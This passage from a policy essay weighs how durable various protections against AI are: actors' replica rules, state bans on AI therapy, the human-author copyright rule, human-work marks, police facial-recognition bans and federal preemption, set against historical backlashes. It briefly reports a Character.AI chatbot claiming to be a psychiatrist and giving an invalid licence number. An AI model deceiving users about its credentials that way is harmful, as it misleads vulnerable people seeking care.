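Members approved the next contract with 91.4 per cent in favour, as Screen Daily reports, and it runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Several of its new terms, listed in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), close gaps in the old one:

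- A replica made from ordinary footage now has the same protection as one made by scanning the actor.
- Studios may still use a replica to alter a performance without fresh consent if they stay within the script, but only a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts.
- Actors who supply a replica of themselves get at least a day's minimum pay, and repeat fees where a live performance would earn them.
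- For productions that start filming from July 2027, studios need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language.
- A studio that sells a replica stays responsible for its use, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same rules.
- Studios may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.

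The strike rule may do the most to help the other protections last. Musicians in the 1940s won their levy by refusing to record. If studios could keep filming with replicas during a strike, actors would lose much of the bargaining power they need to renew the contract.

That rule covers replicas of real performers. The contract deals separately with *synthetics*, AI-generated characters that look human but resemble no particular person. The best known is Tilly Norwood, whose creators caused an outcry in Hollywood in 2025 by promoting her as an actress. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the union was expected to propose a "Tilly tax", under which a producer who used a synthetic would pay into a fund what an actor would have earned. This would have resembled the musicians' levy. The studios refused to consider it because they saw synthetics as still hypothetical.

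The studios agreed that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". It must also bring that value compared with a replica of a real actor, which requires the actor's consent and payment to the actor. A studio must notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer. If a studio breaks these promises, the union can seek damages higher than an actor's fee.

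Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty is itself a deterrent, because he expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule. This is plausible while synthetics are rare, but an arbitrator may eventually have to decide whether saving a few million dollars counts as value. That ruling could make the clause strict or nearly useless. A fixed fee would have been clearer, though studios might have paid it if synthetics saved enough on other costs.

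Both contracts expire in 2030, but renewals could keep their protections in place, as they have kept the musicians' fund going since 1948. The contracts bind only companies that have signed them, and those companies will keep signing only while they need the unions' members.

### Reserving therapy for licensed people

On 1 August 2025 Illinois restricted AI in psychotherapy. *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025) reports that the legislature passed the law almost unanimously, partly in response to news stories about chatbots giving harmful advice.

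The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. If they record or transcribe a session and use AI on it, the client must first agree in writing. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

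The law fits Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern, in which a rule is supported both by people who favor it on moral grounds and by people who profit from it. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) quotes a statement that the law would protect patients and the jobs of the state's thousands of mental health providers. Those providers give up little, because they can still use AI for paperwork.

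Nevada had passed a similar law in June 2025, and five more states followed in 2026. The table draws on *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026) for Nevada and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) for the others.

| State | What the law prohibits | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Offering a chatbot built to provide mental health care, or claiming that one can | June 2025 |
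| Tennessee | AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals | April 2026 |
| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | April 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by therapists | June 2026 |
| Vermont | AI that delivers mental health services independently | June 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy by anyone without a licence, and therapeutic decisions by AI | June 2026, in force from January 2027 |

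As of 10 November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) still listed seven states. The number depends on what counts as a ban. Tennessee's law is mainly about false claims, and Idaho, which is not on the list, passed a similar one, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Other states have lighter rules. Utah lets therapy chatbots operate if they identify themselves as AI and protect users' data, and New York requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy in 2026 but signed another bill, AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

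The reach of the Illinois law depends on what counts as therapy. The law exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and its definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical or professional settings. A regulator might argue that a general chatbot provides therapy when somebody confides in it, but its maker has a fair defence if it never advertised the product as therapy. Yet people in the trial by Shi and colleagues became more willing to discuss personal matters with AI after using ordinary ChatGPT. The law may keep companies from selling AI therapists without preventing many similar conversations with general chatbots.

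Breaches are relatively easy to find because an investigator can open the app and pose as a patient. A Pennsylvania official did so with Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. As Lopopolo recounts, a chatbot called Emilie presented itself as a psychiatrist, gave a licence number that the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help. Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026 under its existing medical licensing law. Therapy laws have an advantage over most rules about AI because states already have licensing boards, investigators and a long-established principle that unqualified people may not treat patients.

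By October 2026, Character.AI's owner was bankrupt. The company had voluntarily restricted some features for minors, but 40 state attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse those restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Restrictions required by statute would also apply to the buyer.

The laws' main weakness is that they may keep some patients from getting help. Many people cannot find or afford a therapist, and a specially designed chatbot may help some of them. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to a chatbot called Therabot. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, much more than in the comparison group, which was on a waiting list. The trial did not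 show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist, and staff watched the conversations for safety. But if larger trials give similar results, the laws will lose much of their moral justification, as the margarine taxes did, and therapists may have to defend them mainly to protect their jobs. A state could avoid this by allowing tested systems under a therapist's supervision.

### Copyright and the human author

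American copyright law protects only works with a human author. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named his AI system as its author. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

The appeals court based the requirement for a human author on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's family can inherit rights in a work, and an owner has to sign to transfer a copyright. A machine has no lifespan, family or signature in this sense. The judges did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, so Congress might be able to change the rule by ordinary statute.

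Thaler's case was simple because his application claimed no human contribution, but most people who use AI contribute something. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not currently give a user enough control to count as the author, but that copyright can cover a person's own text, edits and arrangement of AI material. The game designer Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and he sued after the Office refused to register it. The Thaler rulings do not settle how much human work is enough in such cases.

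Under the rule, anyone may still make or sell AI work, but the seller cannot stop others from copying it. This hurts some businesses far more than others. A film studio earns its money by controlling copies, so it has a strong reason to employ human writers. The writers' contract reflects this by letting a company reject any use of AI that could harm its copyright. A shop that wants a picture for next week's leaflet may not mind if somebody copies it.

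The Copyright Office relies heavily on applicants to disclose what AI produced. Hiding AI's contribution is risky, however, because someone accused of copying the work has a strong incentive to investigate how it was made and can challenge the registration in court. Few other protections against AI give private parties such a strong incentive to uncover violations.

The rule that copyright requires a human author is much older than generative AI. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting, even though a camera made the image. But like the 14-day limit on embryo research, the rule met little serious pressure until technology made it a practical constraint, so its age is weak evidence that it will withstand opposition from companies that sell AI output. Britain adopted a different rule in 1988,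 giving computer-generated works without a human author 50 years of protection. American film studios have reason to accept the human-author rule while people make most of their films, but they could turn against it if AI came to produce much of what they sell.

### Marks for human work and labels for AI work

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an association of American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors may use spelling and grammar checkers, but they must declare that a person wrote the text and sign a licence to use the logo. The Guild lists the book in a public database. Nobody watches authors write, so the mark relies on their honesty and fear of exposure. Harris Tweed inspectors, by contrast, visit weavers and stamp the cloth.

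That fear depends on how well software can detect AI writing. OpenAI released a detector in 2023 and withdrew it within six months. It caught only 26 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. The same year, researchers at Stanford University found that several detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Commercial detectors have since improved a great deal. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas reported in 2025 that the best of those they tested made almost no errors on longer passages and still worked well on text altered by software designed to disguise AI writing. But developers have to keep updating detectors for new models. Detectors also cannot show whether an author took the plot from a chatbot and then wrote every sentence without it.

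In June 2025, the French streaming service Deezer began tagging albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks. It also leaves those tracks out of its recommendations. In a survey Deezer commissioned of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97 per cent failed a test of telling AI music from human music.

Deezer's researchers reported in 2025 that their detector was 99.8 per cent accurate on test recordings. It did much worse when they altered the audio, for example by changing the pitch, or tried it on music from an unfamiliar generator. If a service received 50,000 human-made tracks a day and wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of them, it would still mislabel 100 tracks daily, and the musicians affected would lose listeners until somebody corrected the mistake.

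Labels on AI work become more misleading as generators improve, because when a detector misses an AI track, listeners will probably assume that a person made it. A mark on human work implies nothing about books that lack it, and its owner can tighten the checks if cheating spreads, perhaps by asking for drafts. But the mark is useful only if readers look for it, and readers who express moral objections to AI in surveys may not pay more for marked books.

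Deezer has a commercial reason to keep labeling AI tracks, because it found that most streams of those tracks came from bots used to collect royalties. But Deezer set the policy itself, so the company or a new owner could drop it without anyone else's approval.

### City bans on facial recognition

San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to ban the police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston, Portland in Oregon and more than a dozen other places followed. Campaigners feared constant surveillance and wrongful arrests. Their evidence included a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

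Some of these bans did not last two years. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020, but in July 2022, after a rise in murders, the council allowed the police to use facial recognition when investigating violent crimes. Virginia's legislature barred local police from using it from July 2021 unless a state law authorised it. A year later, the legislature authorised systems that scored at least 98 per cent in federal accuracy tests. Most of the other cities still had their bans in law in 2025.

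Police have found ways around bans on facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked other police forces to run searches for them. San Francisco police made at least five requests, which produced no matches, while Austin officers received results from at least 13 searches. In 2025 the newspaper reported that New Orleans police had for two years received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, although the city's rules, loosened in 2022, still prohibited such general surveillance. The police chief suspended the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

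The bans on police facial recognition are weak on nearly every condition for durability. Most of the people they protect do not know that the software would have misidentified them, while police officers know every unsolved case in which a search might have helped. A city council can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote, and if officers run a search on another force's computer, it may never appear in the case file. As the software improves, the argument that it makes mistakes also weakens, whereas the objection to constant surveillance grows stronger. A rule requiring a judge's warrant for each search might last longer, because it would protect people from surveillance while letting the police use accurate software in serious cases.

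San Francisco's supervisors also had to amend their ban within months because it had unintentionally barred the city from buying iPhones, which can recognise their owners' faces.

### Federal preemption

National law could also override state and local AI laws, which is called *preemption*. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, and called for a national law to override state AI laws.

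An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. States have largely kept regulating AI. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that Illinois and other states were regulating more AI. At the end of September, California's governor was still deciding on a new set of AI bills (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In late 2026, general federal preemption was therefore still a threat, and the state therapy laws were still in force.

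Preemption of state law would threaten some of these protections more than others. It would not affect the human-author rule, which is already federal, or the unions' contracts, which are private agreements under federal labour law. The president's order proposed to leave states free to decide how their own agencies use AI, so limits on police use might survive. Laws on AI therapy are more vulnerable because they restrict what AI companies can sell. Their best defence is that states have long licensed health professionals, and members of Congress may hesitate to vote to allow unlicensed therapy.

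### The strongest and the weakest

The actors' right to refuse a digital replica looks like the strongest of these protections, at least for actors whom studios want to hire. It is defined by an injury, the use of somebody's face or voice without permission, so it should still apply when the technology changes. Actors can often recognise a breach on the screen, and studios can comply at modest cost by asking and paying. Therapy licensing is nearly as strong because it has organised defenders and existing regulators, but patients would lose much more from it if chatbots improved. The human-author rule is probably harder to repeal than either, but it protects people's work only where the buyer cares about owning the result.

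Voluntary labels are the easiest protections to abandon, but governments have so far reversed only police bans. The promise about synthetic actors may be as fragile, since it depends on an undefined phrase that no arbitrator had interpreted when the union's members approved the promise.

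## Whether the historical pattern carries over to AI

Comparing AI with tweed, margarine or supersonic flight is useful only if resistance to AI follows a similar course. Some writers think it will, and expect the current backlash to achieve nothing. Others read the same history as a reason to keep resisting.

### The argument that the backlash will fail

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* begins with Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who asked the Doge of Venice to act against printing in the early 1470s. He complained that cheap books were corrupting young girls and that printers were ruining scribes, and the Doge ignored him. The essay's argument has three premises:

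1. A new technology hurts a few people and benefits many more.
2. The gains are large enough for the winners to ignore the losers' complaints.
3. Hardly any group of workers has completely blocked a technology in the long run.

Transformer concludes that economic resistance to AI will probably be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless".

To show that few people lose, the essay compares the active Luddites, who never numbered more than the low thousands, with as many as a million British textile workers. But the Luddite figure counts only the people who fought, and many others, including handloom weavers, lost their trade without risking being hanged for fighting.

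AI could also hurt more people, and more powerful ones. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that both routine and non-routine mental work are exposed to AI. Transformer concedes that the lawyers, doctors and writers who feel threatened belong to the ruling class, whereas the textile workers had little say in Parliament. However, the most influential members of a profession may benefit. In *Managing the AI Backlash*, Edoardo Campanella expects law firm partners to welcome the automation of their juniors' work as long as the partners keep the most valuable work. The juniors, who have much less influence, would bear the loss.

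The claim that winners can ignore losers also depends on whether the losers find other work. Transformer's example is legal AI, which may leave fewer openings for young lawyers but lower everybody else's fees. In the Industrial Revolution, displaced workers or their children eventually found other jobs, though only after decades in which profits rose and living standards did not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this worked because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to more complex ones. A machine that could do nearly all mental work would take those jobs too. People who gain from cheap legal advice today would then have reason to fear for their own work, and might not ignore the lawyers for long. Nobody yet knows how many workers this would affect, since physical jobs may be harder to automate and customers may prefer a person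 for others. Transformer acknowledges that workers could wait longer for any compensation this time, or never receive it.

The premise that backlashes never block a technology for good is nearly true, but it leaves out the protections that some of them produced. Islanders in the Outer Hebrides still weave Harris Tweed by hand, although power looms took over weaving elsewhere. Cars spread across America, but the Wilderness Act still keeps them out of some areas. Food companies kept using new additives, but an agency can now forbid them. A count of blocked technologies would miss all of these protections.

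Transformer has better grounds for pessimism about jobs. The knitters, the croppers and the cinema musicians did not get their old livelihoods back, and people who want AI to leave their profession exactly as it was will probably be disappointed too, though they may still gain something. "Fruitless" is also harder to defend given the essay's ending, which says that technologies with larger labour savings are more likely to meet serious barriers.

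### The argument that resistance buys time

The historian Jill Lepore draws a more hopeful lesson. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) is about what she calls "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations". According to Park (2026), in *Dr. Jill Lepore*, she told the *Decoder* podcast that pushback from workers, artists and regulators is giving democratic institutions time to catch up. Park writes that she also claims technologies tend to enter society more safely when people resist them early and demand rules.

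Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) defends resistance, arguing that the Luddites objected to a few owners deciding how to use machines and did not fear the machines themselves. The essay therefore calls for rules on how employers deploy AI, including where they may use it to monitor workers or to replace human decision-makers or creative workers.

European resistance to genetically modified crops is good evidence for Lepore's claim. The governments that blocked new approvals got lasting rules on labelling and tracing. Blocking approvals worked because these governments had enough votes to keep refusing and specified which laws would satisfy them. It also helped that European farmers had not yet invested much in the crops.

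Other delays produced much less, because a delay helps only if someone uses the time to found an institution. The Nottingham knitters won the old prices for a few months, and the Swing rioters won no lasting protection even if they did delay the machines. The Luddites are an especially awkward model for Brookings, because they contested the control of machines about as fiercely as anyone has, and their trades ended up with fewer legal protections than before.

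Lepore is vague about what that should be. In NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), an interviewer asked for her plan, and she recommended that people deliberate face to face and get better information. Szalai (2026), in *Rule by automation*, finds that her picture of the democracy we are losing "can verge on sentimental". A worker rushing to vote before the polls close may not recognise it. Lepore also warns in the book that "nobody should trust historians to make predictions", according to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*. Her warning applies equally to predictions that the backlash will fail.

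The largest test of her argument so far is the fight over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she says that "you can kind of hear the screaming of the brakes". *The data center backlash that’s uniting America* (Otchere, 2026) reports that New York passed a statewide moratorium, and reports victories in both Republican and Democratic areas. *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (Huq, 2026) describes a broad, bipartisan reaction in the November elections and cites 46 of 47 local referendums.

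This constituency is impressive, but a ban on data centers mainly protects the people who live near them. It does little for a translator or an illustrator, because the AI that replaces them can run in another state. A moratorium could help more people if legislators said which laws had to pass before it ended, as the European governments did. Huq sees state and local action as a route to national regulation while federal action is blocked. The 1906 food law came about partly this way, because national manufacturers grew tired of meeting different rules in each state. But a national law could override stricter state laws and put little in their place.

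### Guilds and the price of delay

In his 2023 essay, Campanella, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that medieval guilds are a better comparison than the Luddites. Guilds were associations of skilled workers such as notaries, physicians and weavers. They certified quality, kept out competitors and shared the profits with rulers who protected them. In fifteenth-century Cologne, the masters of the linen-twisters' guild banned horse-powered twisting wheels because they feared horses would take their jobs. Guilds more readily accepted inventions that saved materials or improved quality without replacing workers.

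Many of today's professional associations descend from guilds, and Campanella expects them to behave similarly. He thinks doctors, for instance, will probably insist on making the final decision when AI helps with a diagnosis. The state laws that reserve therapy for licensed people fit this prediction well, because they still let therapists use AI for paperwork. But they fit badly with his prediction that Europe would be more exposed to a guild-style backlash than the United States, which had no craft guilds, because seven American states have already passed such laws.

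He also dismissed the Luddite comparison too quickly. He argued that nobody can destroy a digital tool and that AI is unlikely to revive trade unions, because it mainly threatens white-collar workers. Since then, campaigners have opposed data centres, and screenwriters and actors have won limits on AI by striking.

Guilds lasted for centuries and formally ended in Europe only after the French Revolution. Their history suggests that an organised profession with legal backing can delay the adoption of a machine for much longer than a crowd that smashes it. It also suggests that this protection favours those at the top of the profession, since the wealthiest masters often shaped guild rules to suit themselves.

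Campanella is mainly concerned about people outside the guild. He warns that well-organised lobbies "will delay or even derail" the adoption of AI in many sectors, and cites printing as a cautionary example. He says scribes' guilds kept the press from coming into wide use until the eighteenth century. This is hard to believe, since De Strata was already complaining in the 1470s that printers were flooding the market, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats printing as a major condition for the spread of the Reformation.

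The warning is still reasonable without that example. If doctors kept out an AI system that diagnosed cancer earlier, some patients would die without knowing that an earlier diagnosis might have saved them, like the people an earlier covid vaccine would have saved. Anyone who values resistance for the time it provides should weigh that benefit against what people lose in the meantime.

### Speed

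Earlier lawmakers often had a long time to respond. According to Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI*, the spindle of the first Industrial Revolution took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. Even so, Parliament took 31 years to get from its first factory act to salaried inspectors, and Congress took 27 to pass a general food law. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and most American adults have already used a major AI tool.

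When a technology spreads quickly, it is harder to restrict it before people depend on it. The United States banned supersonic flight over land in 1973, before any airline offered a supersonic service. Cars spread so quickly that many families soon owned one and voted with drivers' interests in mind. If a law on AI takes 27 years to pass, it will have to take something away from people who have organised their work around AI.

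Kulveit and colleagues argue that slow lawmaking also prolongs firms' incentive to choose AI over people, even where a person would do the job as cheaply before tax. Firms must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions when they employ people, but they face few equivalent costs when they use AI.

Fast change also increases the risk of drift, which strengthens the case for writing rules against an injury instead of a particular technology.

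Rapid job losses may help campaigners in one respect. Handweaving declined over about sixty years, so the weavers never all faced ruin at once. If AI displaced several professions within five years, their members would be angry at the same time, and the public might still be paying attention. Unions and existing regulators can also move faster than Congress did in 1906. The screenwriters had a contract with AI terms less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

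### One technology in many occupations

The Food and Drug Administration could specialise in food and medicines, but the earlier Brookings report argues that no single agency could cover AI, because its uses range from driving cars to fighting wars. Oversight would have to involve every level of government. This weakens one of the best supports that older protections had, an expert body whose staff and budget depended on a single task. The problem matters less where a suitable body already exists, as one does for therapy.

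AI could strengthen or weaken the constituency for protection. Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. But they would also have to agree with each other. Suppose AI threatens twenty occupations, each with 3 per cent of the voters. If one occupation asks for protection alone, the other 97 per cent of voters may have to pay for it. Together the twenty have 60 per cent of the votes, but each would then pay for nineteen other protections to get its own. An accountant, for example, may want accounting reserved for humans but still prefer a cheap AI lawyer.

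Campanella expects professions to unite on general matters such as data rules and taxes on capital, but expects the fiercest fights to stay within single professions. The history of food law supports uniting on general matters, since the rival trades made no progress until a broad alliance backed a single bill. A broad alliance therefore adds support for rules that many occupations can share, but does little for a long list of separate monopolies.

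### Work that buyers cannot tell apart

When a machine's output looks or sounds like human work, ordinary buyers can't help enforce a protection for that work. Harris Tweed had the same problem, but its inspectors can find nearly all the cloth at three mills.

Writing and recorded music have no equivalent of those mills. A novelist works alone, perhaps on the same laptop that runs a chatbot, and can send the text straight to readers. An inspector would have to watch for months to confirm that a person wrote the book. AI therefore weakens a mark certifying human work much more than power looms weakened the Orb.

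The difficulty of certifying work as human largely disappears where people can watch it being done. Spectators and officials can see who is playing at a chess tournament, and an audience can see who is playing the violin. Recorded sound once took work away from live musicians, but live performance may now be the easiest kind of music to certify as human.

Better imitations also make a trustworthy mark more valuable to buyers who want the genuine product, because they have no other way to identify it. There may be few such buyers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that human creators could end up in niche markets, roughly like the one Harris Tweed has.

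### If nobody needs the workers

Every earlier protection arose in a society that needed most of its people to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need mattered more than anyone noticed. People influence governments and companies openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because those in power depend on them. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights.

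If AI did most of this work, taxes would come mainly from AI profits and a strike would stop very little. Governments could police protests without officers who might refuse an order. No person or machine would have to plan this, because each company and state would be keeping up with its competitors. The public's losses of leverage would also reinforce each other, since companies enriched by AI could spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

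Some expect legal limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more benefit a limit blocks, the more people gain by evading it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. On this view, past limits lasted where people gave up little by keeping them, but keeping limits on AI would mean giving up more every year.

Protections won by withholding labour, such as the musicians' levy and the actors' contract, would weaken first. But many lasting protections did not depend on the labour of those they protect. The children in the mills could not vote, and the Gila forest had no labour to withhold. Voters, charities and firms defended these protections for their own reasons. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these defenders also had influence only because the state and the economy needed people like them. History cannot settle this, because no past society could do without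 human work.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by contrast, calls it "simply delusional" to expect democracies to restrain this kind of power because, it argues, they have never held economic power to account. That overstates the record, since Parliament did restrict mill owners' use of child labour. But voting gives people less influence if politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to do so more and more.

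People without jobs could also live on investments, as pensioners do now. They would depend heavily on the state to respect their property, because they could not go back to work if they lost their savings.

Jedlička objects that the disempowerment scenario leaves out conflict. He argues that people who see their position slipping will organise to resist, and that countries with different institutions will adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds. His precedents, the Luddites and the Swing rioters, show that people are unlikely to give in quietly, but soldiers and courts defeated both groups. His point about countries is stronger, because a protection that fails in one place may survive in another and serve as a model, as the British factory acts did.

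Norway is the main counterexample to the comparison with oil states. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes it as a resource-rich democracy whose sovereign wealth fund plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway's democratic institutions were in place long before it found oil. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass a "token tax" on AI now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates the danger by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments share a good deal of their oil wealth but little of their power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say.

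If workers and voters do lose their leverage, a protection's legal form becomes more important. A union with a four-year contract would have to renegotiate it from a weaker position each time it expired. A constitutional clause or a fund with its own assets would not need regular renewal, although judges and officials would still have to be willing to enforce it.
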